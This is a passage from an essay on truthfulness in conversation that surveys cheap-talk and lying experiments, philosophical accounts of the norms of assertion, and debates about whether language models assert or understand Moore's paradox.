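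Hawley points out that the speaker moves first in a conversation. By asserting something, he asks the hearer to believe him, whereas the stranger in the Trust Game has promised nothing and isn't untrustworthy if he keeps the money. Another difference is that a player who never passes any money on goes home with £10 every time, while someone who never believes anyone ends up with very few beliefs. People in conversation also keep switching between speaking and hearing. These differences weaken the case for treating disbelief as the rational starting point. They help the buyer less, since a lying salesman also asks to be believed.

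Although they disagree, all three accounts explain truthfulness by something other than the accepted purpose of the exchange. The salesman may care about the buyer, fear losing his license or follow a norm against lying. Experimenters can test how strong these motives are by controlling what each player stands to gain.

### Senders who reveal more than theory predicts

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the Crawford–Sobel prediction that a sender reveals less to a receiver as their interests diverge. Their subjects were mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most if the action matched the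 number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a gap *d*, which both players knew. No two subjects met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The correlation between number and message would be 1 if messages tracked the truth perfectly and 0 if they did not track it at all. The correlation between message and action measures how far receivers relied on the messages.

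| Gap *d* | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: actual | Message and action: predicted | Message and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

In Cai and Wang's experiments, communication declined as the interests of senders and receivers diverged, as theory predicts. But except when the gap between their interests was smallest, senders revealed more than the theory allows, and receivers relied more on their messages. Economists call this overcommunication. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds with a gap of 4, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign that experience changed their behavior.

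The receivers did not benefit from the messages at the largest gap. They could have expected to earn 71.6 points a round by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They earned 65.8, while senders earned 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages contained useful information, but the receivers took them too literally.

Overcommunication is also weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Suppose that every sender with a gap of 4 claimed the number he wanted the receiver to act on. He would say 5 when the number was 1, 7 when it was 3, and 9 otherwise. His claim would be true for only one of the five possible numbers, yet the correlation between number and message would be about 0.88, far above the 0.39 that Cai and Wang observed. Some of their subjects apparently did something like this. Of the messages of 5, 44 percent were sent when the number was 1 and only 29 percent when it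 was 5.

Cai and Wang's main explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. Slightly more sophisticated senders exaggerate because they expect to be believed, and slightly more sophisticated receivers subtract the exaggeration they expect. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. Another model, in which players have correct beliefs about each other but make mistakes, also fitted the data fairly well. Neither explanation requires senders to have moral objections to lying, although those who always told the truth may have had them.

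Other laboratories have found the same pattern. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, describes a similar experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, with five states and gaps of 0, 1 and 2, in which senders were again more truthful, and receivers more credulous, than the theory predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated that experiment with Taiwanese subjects, added a simpler version with three states, and also found overcommunication. Overcommunication may not last in every setting. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders address one receiver, who did not know what either of them wanted. The senders consistently exaggerated, and did so more as the experiment went on.

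Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tried to separate honesty from calculation by having teams make decisions and by comparing strategic with non-strategic communication. They found that the vast majority of truthful choices in the strategic setting were also the senders' best replies given their beliefs. For example, a sender who sees a 9 and wants the highest possible action has a reason to say 9 even without caring about honesty. Conscience may still motivate such a choice, but the choice alone is not evidence that it did.

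### Lying when nobody can find out

Experimenters have used simpler decisions to look for conscience more directly. Gneezy's *Deception* introduced a game in which a sender knows which of two states is true and tells the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver then makes a choice that determines what each of them earns. According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), whose paper is also titled *Deception*, Gneezy's subjects deceived mainly when they gained a lot or the other player lost little. A fixed dislike of lying would not explain this, because it would not vary with the other player's loss. A concern for how the money was divided would not be enough either.

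Battigalli and colleagues suggest instead that people tell the truth to avoid guilt, roughly the discomfort of leaving someone with less than you think she expected. This would also explain why people lie without feeling bad in many other situations, such as on a bluffing show, where a contestant who bluffs lets nobody down.

The largest body of evidence comes from an even simpler task, in which a subject rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives that amount of money. The experimenter cannot know whether any one person lied, but can compare a group's reports with what honest reporting would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 such studies, including versions with coins and other random draws, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It puts the reports on a common scale, where 0 is the average if everyone is honest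 and 1 is the average if everyone claims the maximum.

The average was 0.234, on a scale where 0 is honest reporting and 1 is maximal lying. With a die that pays its number in dollars, this would mean about $4.09 a person, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone lied as much as possible. People therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. Abeler and colleagues also report that when people reported many coin flips, fewer than one in 20 claimed the winning side every time. They found that even in the countries where people lied most, they gave up about half of the possible gain.

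In most of these studies the money came from the experimenter, whom subjects might not mind cheating. In almost a dozen it came from another participant, and people behaved in much the same way. This seems to conflict with Gneezy's finding that the other player's loss matters, but the tasks differ in other ways. For example, subjects in a die-rolling study report a fact, whereas Gneezy's sender tries to influence another person's choice.

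Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out what stops people from lying. In one, subjects drew from an urn containing low-paying and high-paying results and reported what they drew. When the share of high-paying results rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely reported one rose by almost 30 percentage points. If people simply disliked saying false things, the mix should not have mattered, because the lie was the same.

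The chance of drawing the high result matters to someone who wants to look honest. Suppose that a fifth of those who draw the low result claim the high one. If only 10 people in 100 draw high, 18 others falsely claim to have done so, and almost two thirds of the high reports are lies. If 60 draw high, only 8 others lie, so about 12% of the high reports are lies and a person who reports high arouses less suspicion. When a computer made the draw, which let the experimenters see the true result, people overreported less, and nobody reported a result worth less than their own.

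In another test, the researchers shifted people's beliefs about how often others reported the high result by more than 20 percentage points, but this had no significant effect on what people reported. Apparently, they were not just copying what they thought others did. This is compatible with Graham's internalized norm, which someone follows whether or not others do. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fit the evidence, and in both, people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

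### What a cost of lying does to messages

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, works out what happens when a biased sender finds lying unpleasant or expensive. The model keeps the Crawford–Sobel game and adds a cost that grows with the distance between the sender's report and the truth. In terms of Nadia's draft, let *s* be its value, *r* Owen's report and *a* the journal she chooses. In Kartik's main example, Owen's total loss is

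(*a* − *s* − *b*)² + *k*(*r* − *s*)²

where *b* is his bias and *k* is how much he minds lying. If *k* is 1, overstating the draft by 0.1 bothers him as much as having it go to a journal 0.1 away from the one he wants.

Suppose Nadia can work out a draft's exact value from Owen's report. How must Owen report for this to be stable?

1. Nadia chooses the journal that matches the draft, so *a* = *s*, which is lower than Owen would like by *b*.
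2. If he sent the report that belongs to a slightly better draft, she would aim slightly higher. He gains 2*b* for each unit by which her choice rises.
3. The higher report is also a bigger lie, which costs him 2*k*(*r* − *s*) for each unit by which the report rises.
4. He has no wish to change his report only if these balance. Writing *r*′ for the rate at which his report rises with the value of the draft, 2*b* = 2*k*(*r* − *s*)*r*′, so *r*′ = *b*/(*k*(*r* − *s*)).
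5. Better drafts get higher reports, so *r*′ is positive, and *r* must be greater than *s*. Owen therefore overstates.

If he reports a worthless draft as 0, his exaggeration soon settles close to *b*/*k*. With a bias of 0.1 and *k* equal to 1, he reports a draft worth 0.5 as 0.6, and Nadia subtracts 0.1. Under cheap talk, he would respond by adding 0.2. Here, a report of 0.7 would get him the journal he wants, but doubling the lie would raise his total loss from 0.02 to 0.04. Telling the truth would also give him a loss of 0.04, because Nadia would take a report of 0.5 to mean the draft was worth about 0.4.

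This fails for the best drafts, because no report can exceed 1. Owen therefore reports 1 for every draft worth more than about 0.86, and Nadia responds to all of them with a journal at about 0.93. She learns the exact value of any draft below that point. Her average loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk. Owen also does better, losing about 0.019 on average instead of 0.041, even counting his discomfort.

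Owen's dislike of lying thus makes him very informative but not truthful. He exaggerates about nearly every draft, and he would mislead Nadia if he stopped.

If *k* falls to 0.25, he overstates some drafts by almost 0.4 and gives the top report to every draft worth more than about 0.62. In the equilibria Kartik studies, if the bias exceeds *k* by 0.25 or more, Owen gives every draft the top report and Nadia learns nothing. Conscience therefore has to be strong relative to the temptation. The die-rolling studies suggest that most people have some resistance to lying for up to $50, but they are weak evidence about a car salesman whose job depends on a sale.

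Conscience also restrains speakers only when they would have to lie. In Kartik's model, the penalty for lying depends on the literal meaning of the message, so Mary could answer John's question about Valentino with a true remark about mononucleosis and incur no penalty. In an extension of the model, a vague statement carries no greater penalty than a precise truth, as long as the true value is among those it allows. The receiver can protect herself by assuming the least flattering of those values, but only if she notices that the statement is vague. Finally, conscience does not deter a speaker who approves of the lie. Jacobo may think that calling Teresa's dress ugly would be worse than lying about it.

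Even a speaker with no qualms about lying may hold back if the listener might take his words at face value. If Owen thinks that Nadia may do so, a large exaggeration risks sending the draft higher than even he wants. Kartik shows that this possibility affects speakers much as a cost of lying does. Because Kartik's cost of lying depends only on the facts and the message, it cannot by itself explain why people in the urn experiment lied more when high draws were common. The explanation must also include the speaker's concern about what others think of him.

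### Reputation, sanctions and checking

A used-car dealer who sells too many bad cars may lose his customers. This threat keeps him honest only if buyers discover the defects, tell other people and can go to another dealer, and if he plans to stay in business. Faulkner mentions tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. It supports cooperation only if nobody knows which meeting will be the last. If the dealer knows which sale is the last, he has nothing to lose by cheating in it, so the threat gives him no reason to be honest in the sale before, and so on back to the first.

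People can also gain a good reputation by looking honest, whether or not they are. In most die-rolling experiments, people reported the second-highest number more often than chance would produce. Some may have claimed a five because a six would look suspicious. A car dealer with the same worry might admit to a scratch but not mention a faulty gearbox. Hawley observes that a true statement can be weak evidence of trustworthiness, because telling the truth sometimes suits the speaker, as when he boasts about a real achievement. To learn whether he is trustworthy, people need to see what he says when the truth doesn't suit him.

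Being watched does not always reduce lying either. *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) added an observer to Gneezy's deception game. Senders lied just as much when the observer knew their identity, could communicate with them, or could expose the lie to the receiver. People lied less in the urn experiment when the experimenters could see the true draw. The results may differ because the observer in the deception game shared the sender's interests, which may have made senders worry less about being seen to lie.

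Sanctions can restrain someone who cares about neither his conscience nor his reputation, but a court or regulator usually has to establish that he said something false, and often that he knew it. Crawford describes the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the technology boom around 2000. Blodget recommended shares in an internet company whose business Merrill Lynch was seeking. The shares then fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5. He kept the favorable rating in public while telling colleagues by e-mail that the stock was terrible. He later received a lifetime ban from the securities industry and a multimillion-dollar fine.

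Few insincere speakers leave such a clear record of what they believe. Without one, an analyst can say he believed his rating but was too optimistic. The punishment also came after investors had relied on the rating, so it could help later investors only by deterring other analysts. And a rule against false statements does not prohibit misleading statements that are literally true, as Bronston's acquittal on appeal shows.

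The car buyer can protect himself most directly by taking the car to a mechanic before he pays. Even a chance of inspection may be enough to keep the salesman honest, provided that he loses something if he is caught lying. Kartik lists random checks backed by penalties, such as tax audits, among the possible sources of a cost of lying. If a salesman gains £500 when a false claim goes undiscovered and loses £2,000 when it is discovered, he gains on average from lying only if the chance of discovery is below one in five.

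Checking works best for facts that leave traces, such as mileage or rust. Nadia cannot inspect Owen's opinion of her draft, and asking another colleague would only tell her that colleague's opinion, which may be equally kind. Checking also takes time and money, and a hearer who had to check everything would gain very little from asking.

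## Whether truthfulness is part of what assertion is

Conscience, reputation and the risk of inspection act on the car salesman from outside. Even if none of them moves him, on one view he has a duty to be truthful when he says that the car has had one previous owner, because anyone who asserts something takes on that duty, whatever the conversation is for. This duty would go beyond the Cooperative Principle, which may require only what the conversation's accepted purpose requires.

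A comparison with promising shows why this reply is attractive. A borrower who promises to repay a loan owes the money whether he promised out of friendship or to end an awkward conversation, because the act of promising creates the duty. If assertion works the same way, Owen breaks a duty as soon as he tells Nadia that her weak draft is good, even if they both want the exchange to calm her. Cooperation alone would still not secure truthfulness, but this would hardly matter, because people who tell each other things would owe each other truthfulness anyway.

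A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942 supports the reply. As *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains it, a speaker can say that it is raining and that you don't believe it, or that it rained yesterday and she didn't believe it then. But she cannot sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," although this may well be true, since it often rains without her knowing. Moore's explanation was that whoever asserts something implies that she believes or knows it. The sentence is not odd if she is only reading it aloud from a worksheet, so the oddness comes from asserting it and not from the words. For the same reason, Owen could not comfort Nadia by saying, "It's good, but I don't think so."

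Moore's paradox shows that assertion is connected with belief, but not what the connection is. Philosophers who call the connection "constitutive" may mean that an insincere statement is not an assertion at all, that a rule of truth, belief or knowledge applies to everyone who asserts, or that everyone who asserts presents himself as sincere. These claims differ a good deal in what they allow the hearer to conclude.

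### Whether a lie is an assertion

*The norm of assertion* (Marsili 2019) sets out the American philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern behavior that would exist without them. People chewed before anyone told them to keep their mouths closed, and someone who breaks that rule is still chewing. Constitutive rules create an activity by defining what counts as what. In chess, attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate. Nobody can break this rule, because a player who leaves the king an escape hasn't given checkmate.

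Searle also gave assertion a sincerity condition: the speaker should believe what she asserts, just as someone who makes a promise should intend to keep it. If this condition were part of the definition of assertion, as attacking the king is part of the definition of checkmate, every assertion would be sincere. But this would not help the car buyer. When he heard "one previous owner," he could not tell whether it was an assertion until he knew what the salesman believed, which is what he hoped to learn from the assertion. If caught, the salesman could also claim that he had never asserted anything.

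So the sincerity condition must be a rule of another kind. Marsili discusses a classification by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, in which someone who breaks a "maxim" of a speech act still performs the act, but defectively, and is open to "blame and disrepute." A lie is still an assertion, just as an insincere promise to pay is still a promise, which is why the person it was made to can complain when the money doesn't arrive.

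The FIPA standard for communication between software agents includes a sincerity condition, but this does not make lies impossible. An agent sends an "inform" message to get the receiver to believe its content. The sender must believe the content too, and must not think that the receiver already knows whether it is true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes these conditions as expectations between honest agents, not physical constraints, so a program can send an "inform" message that it does not believe. The paper therefore classifies each message both by whether the sender believes it and by whether it is true. Ibbieta's accidental betrayal of Gris would count as dishonest but true, because he did not believe what he said.

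### A rule that speakers can break

Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that assertion has exactly one constitutive rule of its own, and he argued that this rule is to assert only what one knows. Greenberg summarizes Williamson's evidence in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* before criticizing the conclusion.

Suppose you hold a ticket in a huge lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Your ticket almost certainly lost, and in fact it did. Williamson thinks it would still be wrong to tell someone flatly, "My ticket did not win." Since the statement is true, a rule requiring only truth cannot explain why it would be wrong, but a rule requiring knowledge can, provided that odds alone do not give you knowledge. Williamson also points to a version of Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Nobody could know this, because anyone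 who knew the first half would make the second half false. People also often answer an assertion with "How do you know that?", which assumes that the speaker knows.

Other philosophers have proposed rules that require truth, justification for believing the statement, or simply belief. The table applies all four to a few examples.

| Statement | Knowledge rule | Truth rule | Justification rule | Belief rule |
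|---|---|---|---|---|
| The salesman lies about how many owners the car has had | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| George, on good evidence, wrongly reports weapons | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Ibbieta tries to lie about where Gris is but gives the right place | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| The ticket holder says that her ticket lost, and it did | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A woman correctly says that a glass skywalk is safe, because the inspection results show it, but she cannot make herself believe it | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |

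In the skywalk example, from Zheng and colleagues, the justification rule allows the woman to assert something she does not believe, and the truth rule likewise permits Ibbieta's assertion. Only the knowledge and belief rules forbid every untruthful assertion. The knowledge rule also forbids George's assertion, which was truthful but mistaken. Someone who thinks that truthfulness in particular is part of what assertion is should therefore defend the belief rule, which the lottery example does not support.

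Whichever rule is right, Williamson allows that a speaker who breaks it has still made an assertion. Marsili's 2019 paper explains how this can be so by separating two statements that writers on the subject often run together:

1. One must assert something only if it has the required property.
2. To assert something is to say it while subject to rule 1.

The first statement is an instruction, which liars violate all the time, while the second is a definition, which nobody can violate. Marsili compares the instruction with a rule of football. A player who takes a free kick must not touch the ball again until someone else has touched it. A player who breaks this rule is still playing football, and only someone playing football can commit that offense.

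Marsili also doubts that calling such a rule constitutive gives it any special status. In the strict sense that Williamson needs, any change to the rules of football produces a slightly different game, so even the free-kick rule is essential to the game people now play. Every other rule is likewise essential to some activity. Williamson is then left claiming only that the rule applies to speakers directly, because they are asserting. A rule against talking with your mouth full also restricts asserters, but only because it applies to anyone who is eating.

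This is enough to give Nadia a complaint against Owen when she sincerely asks for his opinion and he flatters her. He has done wrong as an asserter, even if he was kind and she never finds out. But the rule gives her no more reason to expect Owen in particular to be truthful than the rules of football give a striker to expect that nobody will trip him.

The rule also covers only what a speaker says. Marsili builds this limit into the definition of assertion to exclude implicatures. Bronston and Mary could therefore obey the belief rule while misleading their questioners.

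The purpose of the conversation still matters even if assertion has a belief rule. Suppose Nadia says, "I'm on in ten minutes, just tell me it's good," and Owen tells her it is, though he doesn't believe it. A defender of the rule has to decide whether Owen has asserted anything. If he has, he has broken the rule and nobody minds, which suggests that the rule has little weight on such occasions. If he hasn't, the reason must be that they both understand what the exchange is for, so a hearer has to know the accepted purpose before she can tell whether the rule applies. The same is true of the panel show, if its players assert nothing.

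### Whether assertion has such a rule at all

Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that there is an act of assertion for the rule to govern. A blog post, *Cappelen's Four Arguments Against N-Theories of Assertion* (2010), quotes his claim that what philosophers call assertion is "largely a philosophers' invention." In his view, people say things, and different norms and commitments apply to different sayings. If Cappelen is right, the reply fails, since nothing about the act itself would bind Owen in every conversation. Less radical views also challenge the reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, several philosophers hold that the standard varies with context, so some occasions require knowledge and others something less demanding.

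Greenberg accepts that people make assertions but thinks that assertion needs no rule of its own. A general rule already says that people shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs, such as beliefs based on evidence that is too weak. Someone who sincerely asserts something is acting on a belief. So if the lottery player's belief is not good enough to act on in this way, the general rule explains why she shouldn't assert it. Greenberg restricts this account to sincere assertions and uses other considerations, such as the wrongness of deception, to explain what is wrong with insincere ones. This is awkward for the reply, because Nadia is not deceived when Owen tells her what she has just told him to say, so it is hard to see what would be wrong with his answer on Greenberg's view.

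Marsili argues that truth is the aim of assertion, not its rule. People regard a false assertion as defective because it is false, yet they do not reproach a speaker who had good reason to believe it. George's report was defective in this way, but he was not to blame. This makes sense if he was aiming at the truth and missed. It is harder to explain if he broke a rule, although the philosopher John Turri thinks that defenders of a truth rule can explain it.

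Marsili also offers a test for telling aims from rules. If competent and careful people can typically try to meet a condition and fail, the condition is probably an aim, because people who do their best to follow a rule can usually avoid punishment. By this test, winning at chess is an aim and moving the bishop diagonally is a rule. Careful speakers often say false things, so truth looks like an aim. Marsili offers the test only as evidence, and it isn't decisive, since offside in football is certainly a rule and careful attackers break it regularly.

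By Marsili's test, belief could well be a rule of assertion even if truth is not, because someone who tries to say only what she believes will nearly always succeed. This fits Marsili's proposal in *Truth and assertion* to combine truth as the aim with a rule that does not require truth. In the later *Affermazioni e verità fra regole e scopi*, Marsili (2022) instead tries to derive the limits on what people may assert from the aim of truth together with general principles of cooperation, and finds that these limits are loose and depend on context. If that derivation works, assertion cannot supply the truthfulness that cooperation fails to supply, because the requirement to be truthful itself depends partly on cooperation.

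### Presenting oneself as sincere

Bernard Williams explained assertion without giving it a special rule. On his account, which Greenberg sets out, a speaker asserts something if she utters a sentence with that meaning and thereby either expresses her belief in it or intends the hearer to think she believes it. The second condition covers liars. Hearers can object to an assertion by doubting that it is true or that the speaker believes it. Williams thought both objections follow from the nature of assertion as the direct expression of belief, together with the ordinary values of accuracy and sincerity.

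This account explains why lying works. The salesman's statement is useful to the car buyer only as a sign of what the salesman believes. Because people normally assert what they believe, the buyer can take the statement as such a sign, which lets the salesman mislead him. If assertions did not present speakers as sincere, a lie would be no more persuasive than a line from a play. Honest speakers and liars both need this connection between assertion and belief, so it cannot help the buyer tell them apart.

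Thelma's bald-faced lie to Louise is harder for Williams to explain. Thelma is not expressing a belief, and she can't intend Louise to think that she believes what she says, so on Williams's definition she has asserted nothing. If lying requires an assertion, as Marsili holds, she hasn't lied either. That is hard to accept, because Louise could reasonably say, "Don't lie to me."

Thelma's statement can still count as an assertion if we define assertion by commitment. Marsili describes an influential view on which someone who asserts something commits herself to its truth, which she can do even when her audience knows it is false. Thelma has made such a commitment, so Louise can ask her to defend what she said, and a friend who hears about it later can hold it against her. On this view, presenting oneself as sincere means accepting the responsibilities of a sincere speaker, whether or not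 anyone believes the presentation.

That seems the better account of bald-faced lies, but it weakens the reply. If Thelma can present herself as sincere to someone who knows she isn't, then presenting herself that way is not in itself a reason to believe her. Louise has a reason only if she also thinks that Thelma cares about being held to her word. People can even use an obvious falsehood to show something else. Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post-truth politics*, suggests that people who went along with false claims, contradicted by photographs, about the size of the crowd at the 2017 US presidential inauguration were expressing support for the president. They were on record, and on this reading the falsity of the claim helped them show their support.

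### What a language needs from its speakers

A defender of the reply can shift from single assertions to language as a whole. If people said "It's raining" just as often on dry days as on wet ones, hearers would learn nothing about the weather from the sentence, and children could not learn its meaning from how people used it. A liar who says it is raining depends on other people having used the sentence more truthfully. Philosophers therefore call lying parasitic on honest speech. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, traces the thought to Grice and David Lewis and compares it with Kant's point that false promises would be useless if nobody believed promises.

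In *Convention* (1969), Lewis tried to explain how a population comes to share a language. He analyzed communication through games in which everyone gains if sender and receiver match signals to facts in the same way. Amadae illustrates this with two people who face either one attacker or two. One, the lookout, shouts a number, and both do well only if the other understands it as she meant it. Both therefore have good reason to settle on a shared code and stick to it. Lewis says that a population that does this has a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to say what is true in the language and hearers expect them to.

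Lewis knew that most conversations are not pure coordination games. He considered that each person might want everyone else to be truthful while being free to lie himself. According to Amadae, Lewis answered that people also prefer to live in a community where talk means something, and he ultimately relied on speakers who are "habitually truthful." Amadae objects that this assumes what Lewis set out to explain. The objection is fair if Lewis was trying to show that self-interest alone produces truthfulness, but it has less force if he was claiming only that a language needs habitually truthful speakers.

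Joseph Heath, whom Amadae follows here, thinks that even a little conflict destroys meaning. In his example, a builder calls "block" or "slab" and an assistant brings what he asks for. Then the builder learns that he will be paid by the hour, while the assistant is still paid by the job. The builder now gains from delay, so he sometimes calls for the wrong item. Heath concludes that the builder's speech at once becomes meaningless. But the assistant has to understand "slab" to bring the wrong item. The builder's calls become uninformative, because an assistant who knows about the new wages can no longer tell from them what the work needs. The word still keeps its meaning as long as other builders go on using it for slabs.

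A sentence can remain useful even when speakers are untruthful quite often. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that people indoors have only the reports of those who have been outside. If three in ten of those reports are false, someone who hears that it is raining should raise her estimate of the chance of rain from 50 to 70 percent. She would learn nothing only if half of the reports were false. If more than half were false, the reports would become informative again, because hearers could learn to believe the opposite.

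The lies can also be very unevenly spread. Suppose the people of a town make a million statements a week, including 2,000 by car dealers about the history of their cars. If all 2,000 were lies, 99.8 percent of the town's statements could still be truthful. "One previous owner" would keep its meaning, because people would still say it truthfully about houses, boats and the cars they sold to their friends. Buyers who relied on the overall figure at the dealer's would be wrong every time. Once they noticed, talk between dealers and buyers might settle into one of the uninformative equilibria of the cheap-talk model, without damaging the language.

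So the argument from parasitism is sound, and it establishes that speakers have to be truthful enough, often enough, for words to keep their meanings. It leaves open whether any particular person is truthful, and whether people are truthful about particular subjects, such as used cars or colleagues' drafts. Conflicting interests and kindness tend to concentrate lies on a few subjects, often ones on which hearers most need to rely on a speaker. Late in his career, Grice remarked that an untruthful contribution is hardly a contribution, which Stokke thinks begs the question. The remark is more plausible as a claim about the practice of conversation than about each utterance.

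### What speakers owe and what they will do

Amadae uses the contrast between Lewis and Searle to ask what reasons people have to tell the truth. In one example, two office workers share a basement. One has just come in from the rain and wants to take his colleague's umbrella, so he tells her it's dry outside, hoping she will leave the umbrella behind. In the cheap-talk model, a sender with these payoffs has no reason to be truthful, and the colleague's only protection is to work out what he stands to gain. If he fools her, she can punish him, but nothing in the model entitles her to an apology.

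Searle thinks she is entitled to one. He held that people can have reasons for action that do not depend on what they want. Someone who believes something is already committed to its truth, even if they would be happier not believing it. Someone who says something and means it takes on a similar commitment toward other people, much as they would by making a promise. The man in the basement uses a shared language, which works because people accept such commitments, but tries to avoid the commitment himself. Amadae groups Searle with Grice and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who all thought that speakers owe their listeners truthfulness. In *Trust in Conversation*, Cockburn takes a related view from another tradition. He argues that the important constraints on conversation limit how we pursue our goals with other people, whereas Grice's maxims help people reach their goals.

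Amadae thinks the strategic view is too limited to describe ordinary conversation or support democratic debate, and suggests that teaching it may help rationalize political lying. The paper presents this as a tentative hypothesis and does not measure whether people who learn game theory lie more.

The two views are less opposed than Amadae suggests. Game theorists mainly try to predict what a speaker with given interests will do, whereas Searle describes what the speaker has reason to do. The umbrella thief can owe his colleague the truth and still lie to her. Amadae also argues that game theory has no place for keeping one's word, because players care only about outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players earn 50 each if both cooperate and 25 each if neither does, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate changes none of these payoffs,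 so it gives neither player a reason to cooperate. This is correct for cheap talk, but in Kartik's model lying lowers the sender's payoff. A speaker who felt Searle's commitment strongly would behave like a sender whose payoff falls sharply when he lies, and one who felt it weakly would babble or exaggerate. Experiments, rather than an analysis of assertion, are needed to find out how strongly people feel this commitment.

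### Whether language models assert

If assertion comes with a duty to be truthful, it matters whether an AI assistant can assert anything. *The Polite Liar* assumes that it can. According to the paper, a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar makes an assertion, and so claims knowledge it doesn't have. On this view, models systematically break the rules of assertion.

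Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current models do not assert. They set two requirements for assertion. First, the speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things. A model trained only to predict text does not meet this requirement, though further training for correctness may change that. Second, the people who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice that people maintain by holding one another to its norms. Butlin and Viebahn think that even models trained for correctness fail this second requirement. A user can complain to an assistant and receive an apology, but it isn't clear that the assistant has lost anything.

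Almotahari reaches the same conclusion by way of cooperation. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A cooperative speaker has respect for her partner in the conversation, which means that she gives proper weight to the partner's conversational goal and acts accordingly.
2. In a joint activity, anyone who receives such respect owes it in return.
3. People owe language models nothing of the kind. Someone who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence should apologize, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering has nobody to apologize to.
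4. So language models do not have this respect for people, and they are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert is to use an ability to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds, and that ability requires being able to cooperate.
6. So language models do not assert.

Liars are no exception, because they have the ability but abuse it. The third step is persuasive, but it may not support the fourth. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots nothing because rudeness cannot hurt them. But an assistant that cannot be hurt might still reliably adjust its answers to what the user is trying to find out. Almotahari would deny that this is real respect, because real respect creates a claim to be respected in return. A critic could accept that and conclude only that conversation does not always require real respect.

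Other philosophers think that models can assert, or do something close enough. Freiman and Miller, quoted by Almotahari, ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the gate number in the same way from both. By contrast, Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote lecture that assertion requires personhood, so chatbots produce only "loose talk." Schlangen's slides also include the reverse argument, in which someone who is certain that models assert accepts the same premise and concludes that models are persons.

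The disagreement extends to whether a language model's words mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues instead that the sentences have their ordinary meanings because of their connection to human speech communities, even if the chatbot means nothing by them. That would make models an extreme case of the dependence that the parasitism argument describes. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that people engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat the outputs as meaningful, but can still learn about the world from them.

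Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models, eleven with downloadable weights and Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences about a speaker called Robin. Some followed Moore's pattern, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Others were plainly coherent or plainly contradictory. Like people, the models generally judged the Moorean sentences less sensible than the coherent ones and more sensible than the contradictions. When the context showed that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and by 40 without it. Acceptance of coherent sentences rose much less.

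The researchers then asked the models what Robin might say in various situations. Most models answered as though she followed the belief rule. If her evidence showed that the skywalk was safe but she believed that it wasn't, they answered that she might say it wasn't safe. Most ruled out her saying that it was safe but that she didn't believe it. But when the researchers presented that last sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, many of the same models chose the situation in which they had ruled it out. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Qwen models and Haiku also named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

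The experiment shows that a model can know the rules of assertion well enough to discuss them without consistently using them to interpret a speaker. This should discourage anyone who hoped that models would learn truthfulness as they learned language. Because Robin is a human character, the experiment does not show whether a model states only what it believes.

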